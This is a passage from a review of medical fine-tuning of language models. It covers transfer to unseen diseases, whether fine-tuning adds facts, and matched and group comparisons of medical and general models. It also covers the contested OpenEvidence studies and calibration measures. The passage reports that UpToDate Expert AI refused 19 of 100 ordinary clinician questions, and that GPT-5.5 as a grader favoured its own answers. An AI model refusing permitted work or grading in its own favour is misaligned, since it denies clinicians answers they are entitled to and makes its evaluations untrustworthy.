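| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MINT | 47.6% | 7.0% |

For diseases in the training set, MINT was at least as accurate on these notes as on held-out patients from its own database, where it was correct about 43% of the time. Its training on these diseases carried over to new patients and to a different style of text.

On diseases outside its training set, MINT was less accurate than Llama, the model it started from. It got 186 fewer notes right out of 4,342, a far larger drop than chance would produce. The original Llama did better on these diseases than on those in the training set, so they were not inherently harder.

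Fine-tuning seems to have narrowed the range of diseases that the model considers. Each version listed ten diagnoses. On diseases missing from the training cases, counting the second to tenth diagnoses raised the original Llama's accuracy by almost 9 points, but after supervised fine-tuning it added less than 1 point. The fine-tuned models probably filled their lists with diseases from training. Wang and colleagues found that 377 of the 396 missing diseases appeared in neither the preferred nor the rejected answers in the training data. Nearly all of MINT's answers were still real disease names, so a doctor would get no hint that the patient's disease was outside the list.

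On these figures, MINT gets more cases right than retrieval if over about 24% of patients have a disease from its training set. In the test, 27% did, and the two systems were nearly level. Across patients with and without a training-set disease, MINT got 18.1% of cases right and retrieval got 17.3%. (The paper gives 20.2% and 17.6% for all notes together, which doesn't quite fit its figures for the two groups.) A clinic that sees mostly well-known syndromes could be well above the 24% threshold, but the 528 diseases in the training set leave out most of the more than 7,000 rare diseases that doctors have described.

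The test used synthetic notes, which are tidier than what doctors write, so it shows little about how the models would perform at another hospital. The automatic grader also accepted a disease name if its spelling was about 80% similar to the right one, so it would probably have accepted type 2 of a syndrome when the correct answer was type 1. But that would raise every version's score, so it is unlikely to explain the pattern.

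### RareSeek and the format of the record

RareSeek-R1 had much broader training. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 500 million tokens of text, including 48,852 hospital records, 35,722 entries from textbooks, guidelines and disease encyclopedias, 30,101 published case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. They then trained it on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning, most of them written by the larger DeepSeek-R1.

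Nguyen and colleagues cite RareSeek as a second system that did much worse outside its training data. It scored 68.4% on records from its own institutions and 39.2% on RareBench. Both figures match the original paper, but they leave out two results that change the meaning of the comparison.

| Test cases | Input | RareSeek | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,306 patients, same institutions as in training | Full record | 68.4% | 48.7% (OpenAI o1) |
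| 283 patients, other hospitals | Full record | 71.9% | 57.8% (GPT-5) |
| 1,197 RareBench cases | List of features | 39.2% | 35.3% (GPT-5) |
| The same 4,306 patients | List of features | 19.2% | not stated |

RareSeek's accuracy did not fall on cases from other hospitals, but it fell from 68.4% to 39.2% on RareBench, which gives the model only a list of clinical features for each case. Most of that drop probably comes from losing the scans, test results and course of illness, and little of it from the cases being new. When Yang and colleagues reduced their own patients' records to such lists, accuracy dropped to 19.2%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the RareBench score, because software extracted their lists automatically, while experts curated the RareBench ones.

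However, the test at other hospitals was fairly easy. It covered only 21 diseases, compared with 75 in the test at the training institutions. GPT-5 scored 57.8% on it, while no general-purpose model in the comparison scored above 48.7% at the training institutions. The outside hospitals also belong to a regional data platform in Tianjin that puts records into a standard form, and some of the training records came from other hospitals on that platform, so hospitals unconnected to the training data would be a harder test.

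The mix of diseases may affect accuracy more than the hospital does. Yang and colleagues also tested RareSeek on 147 patients from the Guangzhou hospital that had supplied many of its training records. These patients had 109 different diseases, and all had undergone genetic sequencing. Given their full records without the genetic results, RareSeek ranked the right disease first in 31.2% of cases, less than half its usual rate for the training institutions.

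To measure what the training added, Yang and colleagues gave the same training to several general-purpose and medical models. Accuracy rose on average by 21.3 points at the training institutions, 17.5 points at the other hospitals and 8.3 points on RareBench (the paper gives percentages, presumably meaning percentage points). The gain was about four-fifths as large at the other hospitals as at the training institutions, but only two-fifths as large on RareBench's bare lists. The RareBench gain could partly reflect memorization, because some RareBench cases come from the medical literature, as did 30,101 of the training documents. Nguyen and colleagues rated the study at high risk of this kind of leakage, as they did 18 of their 19 results.

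### The stroke system at a second hospital

In *Stroke Diagnosis and Prediction Tool Using ChatGLM*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a model at a hospital whose records looked different from the training records. They trained an adapter for ChatGLM-6B, a small general-purpose model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on emergency records from Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital. The records covered 1,885 patients with symptoms such as weakness on one side or trouble speaking, about half of whom had had a stroke. The model's input was the doctor's notes and the written brain scan report. On the tenth of patients held back for testing, it separated strokes from other conditions with 71.3% accuracy before fine-tuning and 99.0% after.

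This system's accuracy fell to 95.5% in 230 patients whom the training hospital admitted in a different period, and to 79.1% in a group from another hospital. The 95.5% therefore measures transfer to new patients within the same hospital.

The other hospital supplied 105 patients. Its records lacked scan results, mode of arrival and marital history, but included a section on the nervous system that the training records did not have. The fall of 16 points therefore reflects different patients, different notes and missing evidence, and the published figures don't separate these effects. The reported rates imply that the system missed 13 of 69 strokes and wrongly flagged 9 of the 36 other patients. That error rate would be dangerous in an emergency department, even if much of it came from the missing scans.

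The model still correctly distinguished bleeding from a blocked artery in 97.1% of the second hospital's stroke patients. Doctors normally need a scan to do that, so the notes probably mentioned the scan result. If so, the test was easier than a real emergency, when the doctor has not yet seen a scan.

Other tasks transferred badly even within the training hospital. Accuracy in deciding who needed clot-dissolving treatment fell from 89.4% on the held-back patients to 60% on the 230 patients from a different period. For strokes caused by a blocked large artery, accuracy at the second hospital was 83.3%, but the model found only a third of these patients. Accuracy was high because most patients did not have such a blockage.

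Fine-tuned models may transfer more easily when the input is standardized. Patel and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model that detects cancer from measurements of DNA fragments in the blood. It scored 0.912 on outside patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Laboratory measurements probably vary less between hospitals than doctors' notes do, although one good result can't establish this.

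### Whether fine-tuning adds facts

MINT failed on the missing diseases because no training case covered them. It is less clear whether a model reliably learns a new fact that the training set does contain. Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested this outside medicine in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*. They trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B-chat, a small, old general-purpose model, on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library that was probably too new to appear in the model's pretraining data.

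On test questions that closely resembled the training questions, the model was right about 80% of the time, though almost half of those answers included extra details. The researchers then looked at 39 Lamini functions from the training data. The model gave an acceptable description of 20 of the 23 functions whose names reveal their purpose, such as "add_data" and "cancel_job", but of only 3 of the 16 with less helpful names, such as "improve".

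Only functions that passed went on to the next test, in which the model had to name the right function for a task. It named 9 of the 20 with clear names and none of the 3 with unusual names. The reported 0% for unusually named functions is therefore based on three functions, and the 3 out of 16 is stronger evidence. When the model had to choose from a set of similar names, it picked the right function for 1 of the remaining 9, so it had apparently been guessing from the names. Something similar could happen with drugs. A model can say that a new drug ending in "-pril" lowers blood pressure without having learned anything about it, but a brand name doesn't provide that clue.

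The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows, and adds new facts only slowly. The main experiments behind this idea are in Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as where a town is or who founded a company. They asked the model each question 170 times with varied prompts and counted a fact as unknown if no answer was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

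The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them made little difference. With more training the model memorized them too, and its accuracy on other questions fell. The researchers summarized the pattern as

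$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Suppose half of the set is unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%. The actual scores at the two stages were 43.0% and 38.8%, a fall of the same size.

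After training exclusively on facts it did not know until it had memorized them all, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the original model had always got right. It had apparently learned to produce an answer whether or not it had any basis for one.

Training on known facts taught the model more than a format, and the most useful examples were facts it got right only some of the time. Training on those raised its accuracy on other facts of this kind to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. Most diseases probably appear in a general-purpose model's pretraining data, but the model may recall them unreliably. Fine-tuning on these familiar diseases could then make it right more often without adding medical knowledge.

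Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short factual questions, but diagnosis requires more than recall. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeated the test with facts about invented people (birth year, death year, field of study and university), so they knew exactly which facts were new to the model. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and checked the main results on three others with up to 32 billion weights. When every training example of one kind, such as field of study, was new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and accuracy on unrelated real-world questions also fell.

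These results support Gekhman and colleagues' findings but change the practical advice. The harm appeared after only three passes through the data, a common number in clinical fine-tuning, so stopping early may not be enough. A few new facts with no known facts of the same kind beside them did more damage than a larger number mixed with known ones. Adding a small set of known facts near the end of training undid much of the harm. Neither group tested this on clinical text, but by analogy, a case set made up only of diseases new to the model would be the riskiest kind, and including some common diseases might reduce the harm.

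Yang and colleagues built part of RareSeek's training text from Orphanet, OMIM and the Human Phenotype Ontology, three reference databases on rare diseases and their features. They also let the model search the same databases. On 5,213 Phenopacket Store cases, described only by their features, the fine-tuned model was right 21.0% of the time on its own and 41.4% when it could search the databases. Training on the databases evidently had not made their contents fully available to the model.

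Other results suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model something new. After fine-tuning on the case reports of Wu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B found the right disease within ten attempts in more of the test cases than before. By the standard of Gekhman and colleagues, many of these additional cases would have counted as unknown to the model before fine-tuning. But the model may well have known of those diseases and only learned to connect them with a case. The rise from 3.4% to 47.6% in MINT is stronger evidence, though part of it must come from learning which few hundred diseases to expect.

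### Broader cases, medical text and reinforcement learning

Defenders of fine-tuning can reply that these failures come from narrow training. A broader set of cases covers more diseases. Continued pretraining, in which the model reads large amounts of medical text before any question-and-answer training, presents each fact in many wordings. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers without training the model to imitate statements it has no basis for.

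RareSeek is the best evidence for training on broader case sets, since training improved its results on every test set for which Yang and colleagues report the gain. But its encyclopedia and textbook entries alone cover 6,820 diseases, so few test diseases can have been completely new to it. Broad training may work mainly by covering more diseases, which is different from transfer to new ones. Broad training also didn't help everywhere. On the Phenopacket Store, RareSeek scored 21.0% without lookup, no better than the 23.6% that Nguyen and colleagues list for OpenAI's o1-preview, a general-purpose model with no such training. To measure transfer properly, researchers would have to keep whole diseases out of the training data, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

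Experiments by Dang and colleagues give some support to continued pretraining. They used it to teach a model facts before fine-tuning, and the model could then answer questions about people who never appeared in its fine-tuning data. Those were simple facts about invented people, and clinical knowledge is much messier. Results from medical models are mixed. Google's MedGemma 1.5, with 4 billion weights and broad medical training, listed the right disease among its ten guesses for 32.5% of MINT's held-out patients, compared with 5.2% for the original Llama 3.2-3B. The two come from different model families, so medical training may not explain the whole gap. Meditron3-70B, another medical model, scored only 15.4% on the Phenopacket Store, where most models without retrieval scored between 19% and 24%.

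The argument for reinforcement learning is weaker, at least for diseases that the model never names and so is never rewarded for. MINT and direct preference optimization, related methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers, scored 7.0% and 7.7% on diseases outside the training set, slightly below supervised fine-tuning at 8.5%. These results aren't a fair test of reinforcement learning in general, because the preferred answers came from a fixed list of diseases. Rewarding any correct diagnosis, on cases not limited to a fixed list, might narrow the model's answers less.

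## Accuracy of medical models compared with general ones

MINT was less accurate on unfamiliar diseases than Llama, the model it came from. Comparing a medical model with some other model can give the opposite result. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) tested Med42-70B, a medical version of the older general-purpose model Llama 2, on 347 multiple-choice case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Med42-70B got 56.5% right, 13 points more than the Llama 2 model of the same size. But Llama 3 8B, a newer general-purpose model about a ninth as large, got 64.3%. Medical training had clearly improved Llama 2, but a doctor would still have got more correct answers to these questions from Llama 3 8B.

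People often confuse three ways of comparing medical models with general ones. A matched pair compares a medical model with the general-purpose model it was built from. Both have the same size and original training, so a difference in scores measures the effect of the added training, at least on that test. It doesn't show whether a hospital would do better with some third model. A group comparison tests several medical models against several general ones. It can show which kind was the better choice at the time, but the models in the two groups usually differ in size and age as well as in medical training. A product comparison tests a commercial clinical tool against a frontier model (one of the strongest general-purpose models available). This can help a buyer, but a product combines a language model with a search system, instructions and an interface, and outsiders usually can't tell which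 of them produced the result.

### Llama, Mistral and their medical versions

Dorfner and colleagues expected the medical models to be more accurate than the general ones. They chose 140 case challenges from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and 347 from NEJM, all recent enough that they were probably not in the medical models' training data. The table gives the share of correct answers for the seven medical models they tested alongside a general-purpose counterpart.

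| Medical model | Counterpart | JAMA, medical | JAMA, general | NEJM, medical | NEJM, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B | 66.4% | 65.0% | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Med42-70B | Llama 2 70B | 52.9% | 45.7% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | Llama 2 70B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral 7B | 53.6% | 52.1% | 46.7% | 46.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 27.9% | 52.1% | 37.2% | 46.4% |
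| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 17.9% | 57.1% | 30.0% | 64.3% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 44.3% | 4.9% | 26.8% |

OpenBioLLM-70B answered two more JAMA questions correctly than Llama 3 and two fewer NEJM questions, which is no real difference. Med42's gain on the NEJM cases is the only gain in the table that is clearly too large to be due to chance. Three of the four small medical models did much worse than their general counterparts.

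Lost medical knowledge is unlikely to explain all of those drops. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, but Meditron-7B scored 4.9% on the NEJM cases, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Dorfner and colleagues had to rearrange the prompt to get comprehensible text from it. They also used the assistant-trained version of each general-purpose model. If developers built a medical model from the raw pretrained version instead, the comparison mixes the effects of medical data and weaker assistant training.

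The large models differed more on other tasks. One test checked whether a model recognized that a long fictional patient record did not contain the answer to a question. Llama 3 70B scored 91.7% and OpenBioLLM-70B 62.9%, although the two were level on the case challenges. On summarizing patients' questions, every medical model scored below its general counterpart. Dorfner and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning erased some general ability, or that developers had tuned their models to the standard exam sets. They couldn't check the second explanation for OpenBioLLM or JSL-MedMNX, because the developers don't report their training data.

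### Matched pairs since 2025

Newer medical models mostly score a few points higher than the models they are based on. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey, covers 61 models on 30 public medical tests. Six of the 61 are medical models, including three versions of MedGemma. Warner and colleagues call medical training a near-Pareto improvement, meaning the medical versions did better on some tests and worse on almost none.

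The clearest exception is probably Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model with 235 billion weights. It was very likely built from Qwen3 235B Thinking, a general-purpose model of the same size. Warner and colleagues ranked models by win rate, roughly how often a model beats the others. On tests with checkable answers, Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 0.598 and Qwen3 0.603. On open-ended tests graded by other language models, Baichuan-M3 had 0.568 and Qwen3 0.516. The medical training apparently improved free-text answers, or at least their appeal to the graders, but not accuracy on questions with a fixed answer.

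Even the gains in such pairs may not come entirely from medical training. Developers often train a medical model to reason at length before it answers, and Warner and colleagues found that this kind of training usually raises scores by itself. If the general-purpose counterpart lacks it, the measured gain includes an improvement that reasoning training on any subject might have produced.

Two further papers give the change in accuracy on multiple-choice exam sets for seven pairs.

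| General-purpose model | Change after medical fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +6.3 points | *Tug of Watts* |
| Apertus-70B | +5.3 | *MeditronFO* |
| OLMo-2-32B | +4.9 | *MeditronFO* |
| Apertus-8B | +3.3 | *MeditronFO* |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.6 | *MeditronFO* |
| EuroLLM-22B | +0.2 | *MeditronFO* |
| EuroLLM-9B | −0.2 | *MeditronFO* |

*Tug of Watts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 74.7% to 81.0%. Six medical subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, make up two-thirds of that average, since the published averages for smaller models can be reproduced only if each subject counts as a separate test. On MedQA, the fine-tuned model scored 72.3%, compared with the 96.9% that Freyer and colleagues measured for the general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol.

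*MeditronFO* (2026) describes a medical training set and six models fine-tuned on it. The last three changes in the table are within the margin of error. The Gemma result depends a lot on the training recipe, since Google's own medical version, MedGemma, gained 6.8 points over Gemma in one side-by-side test, though it lost 2.3 on the Spanish residency exam.

Fine-tuning also lowered the scores of four of the six models by 17.6 to 31.4 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. Gemma-3-27B was one of the four, and it made no measurable gain on the exams. Dorfner and colleagues found a more severe form of this problem. Warner and colleagues also found that medical models tend to ignore formatting instructions and give right answers in unexpected forms, so they wrote a more forgiving grader to avoid understating what the models know. Such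 a grader hides formatting errors, which matter when software has to read the answers.

All six *MeditronFO* models improved on HealthBench, in which graders score responses to health conversations against physicians' criteria. Apertus-70B rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, but much of that gain came from longer answers, which meet more criteria. Adjusted for length, it scored 40.3%, compared with 35.7% for the original model, so the gain shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6. After this adjustment, the gains remained statistically significant for four of the six models.

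Medical training can also damage skills that exams rarely test. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested models on questions about the numbers in clinical text. MedGemma did arithmetic almost as well as Gemma, the model it came from, but its accuracy was 20 to 60 points lower than Gemma's on comparing values and on combining several of them. Doctors routinely do both, for instance when checking whether a patient's kidney function is getting worse. Meditron3 lost more accuracy when its developers started from Llama 3.1 than when they used a similar training method on Qwen2.5. MedGemma was also among the models with near-universal gains in the survey by Warner and colleagues. The results probably differ because the two papers test different skills.

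Medical training may help most in subjects that the general model knows badly, such as medicine in German, because most training text is in English. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes three general-purpose models that researchers trained further on German medical web text and then merged with other weights to restore their ability to follow instructions. The model with 7 billion weights scored much higher on German medical tests, but the training also made the models wordier and more prone to mixing languages.

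Most of these gains are on exam questions and may not carry over to hospital work. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a test from hospital data and found that even advanced general models were far less accurate on real clinical decisions than on exams.

### Medical models as a group

Medical models have done worst against general ones in studies that compare groups of models. Kim and colleagues tested seven general-purpose and four medical models on seven hallucination tasks. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

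The tasks come from a test called Med-HALT. Three of them check reasoning by asking a model to judge whether a suggested answer is right, notice that none of the options is correct, or recognize a nonsensical question. The other four check how well it remembers PubMed, the database of biomedical papers, for example by asking for a paper's web address given its abstract. A model that hasn't memorized the address can only decline or invent one. These four tasks probably favor larger models, which memorize more, and a doctor who wanted the address would search for it.

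The medical and general models also differed greatly in size and age. In an earlier version of the paper, the medical models were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlpaCare-13B, all built on Llama models. They were compared with models such as o1-preview, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0, which OpenAI and Google released between May 2024 and February 2025. PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca hallucinated about 60% of the time. PMC-LLaMA was weak even for a medical model, as its version with 7 billion weights got only 2.3% of the NEJM cases right in a test by Dorfner and colleagues. The current version of the paper includes MedGemma, a 2025 model, which narrows the age gap but not the size gap.

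A model's age and size both affect its scores enough to confound the comparison. Dorfner and colleagues tested two general-purpose models of nearly the same size on the NEJM cases. The one from the Llama 2 generation scored 26.8% and the one from the Llama 3 generation scored 64.3%, a bigger difference than the gap between the groups that Kim and colleagues compared. Warner and colleagues found average win rates of 0.373 for the smallest models, 0.546 for the largest open ones and 0.645 for the commercial ones. They left older medical models out of their survey because these were "severely outdated". Among models of similar age, they found that Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion weights, beat much larger general-purpose models such as MiniMax M2.

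So the 25-point gap is a good reason to be wary of those four medical models, but it is weak evidence about the effect of medical training. *MedVH* found that medical image-and-text models hallucinated more than general ones but scored better on standard medical tasks. This result is harder to attribute to the medical models being weaker overall, because weaker models should have done worse on both.

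Kim and colleagues also had physicians examine the hallucinations that remained, and 64% to 72% were failures of reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge, such as putting events in the wrong order or mistaking one finding for the cause of another. This suggests that giving a strong model more medical facts would fix only a minority of its errors. The results are less informative about medical fine-tuning, because the physicians annotated only 20 NEJM case records, picked partly for their difficulty, and all five models were general-purpose (o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini). Training on worked cases is also supposed to improve reasoning, and these figures don't show whether it does.

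### OpenEvidence and UpToDate against frontier models

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a December 2025 preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two medical AI products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence is a chat tool that answers physicians' questions with references to the literature, and UpToDate Expert AI is a similar tool from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference. The version that *Nature Medicine* published on June 12, 2026 used newer general models and added ratings by physicians.

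The published study had three stages. The first used a sample of 500 MedQA questions, and the second used 500 HealthBench items, which three frontier models graded by majority vote. The third used 100 real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers to these questions from 1 to 4, with three physicians per answer, without knowing which system had written them. This last stage also included Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results. The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the physician ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

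| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Physicians' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which is too small a gap to distinguish general from clinical tools. On HealthBench, the gap was more than 14 points. The physicians' ratings of the two groups differed by about 0.3 on a four-point scale, and all twelve physicians rated the general models higher overall. They agreed poorly about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, most disagreements were by a single point, and averages over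 100 questions can be reliable even when single ratings are not.

The clinical tools did not differ significantly from the other systems in harmful content or hallucinations, though 100 questions were enough to detect only a large difference. At a reviewer's request, the researchers also sorted the notes that physicians had attached to low scores.

| System | Factual error | Incomplete content | Safety-critical omission | Disorganized |
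|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

OpenEvidence received about as many notes for factual errors as the general models, but far more for omissions. The researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, because it scored lowest on clarity (2.84). That conclusion seems too lenient, since twelve notes were about missing safety information. The counts are only a rough guide, because the notes were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards. UpToDate's main problem was that it refused 19 of the 100 questions.

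The study can't show whether medical fine-tuning helps, because neither company has published which model its product uses or how it trained that model. The researchers wrote that they could not definitively explain the result. The study doesn't test retrieval either, because the general models had web search switched on.

### The dispute over the study

The reviewers raised most of the objections before publication. OpenAI created HealthBench, and in the first draft an OpenAI model was the only grader and an OpenAI model came first. One reviewer thought it highly likely that OpenAI had used its inside knowledge of HealthBench in developing later GPT models. Both public tests could also have been in the general models' training data. The researchers queried the clinical tools by hand through a browser and the general models through a programming interface (API), a difference that can change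 the length and layout of answers. One reviewer also mentioned a safety test called NOHARM, on which a specialized system had narrowly beaten the best general one.

The researchers responded by adding the physician stage and the panel of three graders. They dropped their statistical comparison of general and clinical tools as categories because it had only three systems against two. A reviewer asked them to match answer lengths, but they declined, saying that length and layout are part of what a doctor gets from each product. The reviewer was still uneasy about models grading models ("We are being played by the tech companies") and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the primary evidence, as they are in the final paper.

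*Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article by Spichak (2026) in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction and a public apology, citing "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". The company said that the researchers had asked for access to its API to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the rules required. UpToDate criticized the lack of a rigorous reference standard and the small sample, which outsiders could not reproduce because the researchers had published only examples of the 100 questions.

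The conflict-of-interest charge, if true, would be a reason to distrust the design choices, but it wouldn't change the scores. The complaint about contaminated tests is sound for MedQA and HealthBench but doesn't apply to the 100 private questions. The weakness of those questions is that clinicians had asked them of a version of GPT, so they are the sort people already take to a general-purpose chatbot. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that ratings of the answers would also favor frontier models because those models are more fluent, although she and another outside expert found this stage the most convincing.

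According to a later TechTarget article, OpenEvidence advertised that its new model had answered all 660 questions in a MedQA set correctly, compared with 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, a difference of about two questions. The company also claimed the lead on HealthBench Professional and NOHARM, but cautioned that such tests leave out the doctor who uses the tool.

### A second physician study with the opposite result

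Less than a month after the *Nature Medicine* paper, physicians in another blinded study preferred OpenEvidence to three general models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties. The main measure was the win difference, which is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, it was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

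The company's role in the study is a concern. None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and, Spichak reports, paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 of them, and 149 (1.2%) finished. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and the lead was smaller among those who did not. Every system also came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time.

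Each study took questions from the kind of tool that won, which may explain part of the contradiction but can't explain all of it. Both studies also used HealthBench items, on which OpenEvidence trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points in one and had a win difference of +14.1 in the other. Vishwanath and colleagues had language models score these answers against fixed criteria, whereas Feng and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers was better. The versions tested also differed, and Feng and colleagues obtained OpenEvidence's answers through its API to avoid the formatting faults and cut-off text that can come from copying out of a browser. Such faults might account for some of the low clarity score in the earlier study.

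Feng and colleagues also tested language models as graders, and the results weaken the case for the three-model panel. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. A panel of models picked the same winner as the physicians, but the average correlation between the panel's ranking of the systems and the physicians' was −0.07, essentially zero. The physicians' ratings are not a gold standard either, since they took a median of about two minutes to submit each one.

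### Medical training inside general models

Frontier models are trained on a great deal of medical text, and their developers employ physicians to write and grade health answers, so the label "general-purpose" is misleading if it suggests a lack of medical training. HealthBench is one product of such work, and its physician-written criteria can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning as well as a test. Warner and colleagues published eight of their medical tests in a form meant for reinforcement learning, and any developer can use them. Developers mostly keep secret how much of this work goes into a given frontier model. It is quite possible that GPT-5.2 was trained on more physician feedback than either of the clinical tools it beat.

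Companies also build clinical products on general models. A blog post by Respan, a software vendor, lists HealthBench Professional scores of 43.7 for physicians working without AI, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.4. The two OpenAI systems are more closely matched than anything compared in the two physician studies, because they share the same underlying model. But OpenAI made both the product and the test, and search or instructions could explain the product's 11-point lead without any change to the weights.

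The same problem affects true matched pairs to a lesser degree. Gemma had already been trained on a lot of medical text before Google made MedGemma from it, so the difference between them measures the value of more medical training. That extra training adds less when the general model's medical training was better.

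## How errors change after medical fine-tuning

Medical fine-tuning can make a model get some questions wrong that it used to get right, even as it learns to answer others correctly. This happened when Google made MedGemma from Gemma. A change of a few points in accuracy therefore doesn't show how a model's errors changed. To find out, researchers have to sort the errors of the original and fine-tuned models by type and check how confident each model was when it made them.

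### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose a system checks 200 prescriptions, 100 of which contain a dangerous drug interaction. It gives each prescription a risk score and flags those above a threshold. A false negative is a dangerous prescription that the system misses, and a false positive is a safe one that it flags.

Training can improve discrimination, which is how well the scores separate dangerous prescriptions from safe ones. Better discrimination can reduce both missed dangerous prescriptions and false alarms. But training can also simply lower the threshold for flagging, so that the system flags more prescriptions of every kind, missing fewer dangerous ones but raising more false alarms. The numbers in this table are made up.

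| System | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Safe, flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| After training, lower threshold only | 85 | 15 | 50 | 67.5% |
| After training, better discrimination | 85 | 15 | 15 | 85% |

A study that counted only the interactions caught would find the same gain in both trained systems. Accuracy tells them apart, but it is a poor guide to harm. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the untrained system causes 300 units of harm and the one with the lower threshold causes 185, although its accuracy is worse. In general, if a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a miss costs $C_{FN}$, the least harmful policy is to flag every case whose probability of being dangerous exceeds

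$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}},$$

which is 0.10 in this example.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Expected calibration error

The rule for setting the threshold works only if the system's probabilities are accurate, so calibration matters as well as discrimination. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, and in each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

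$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

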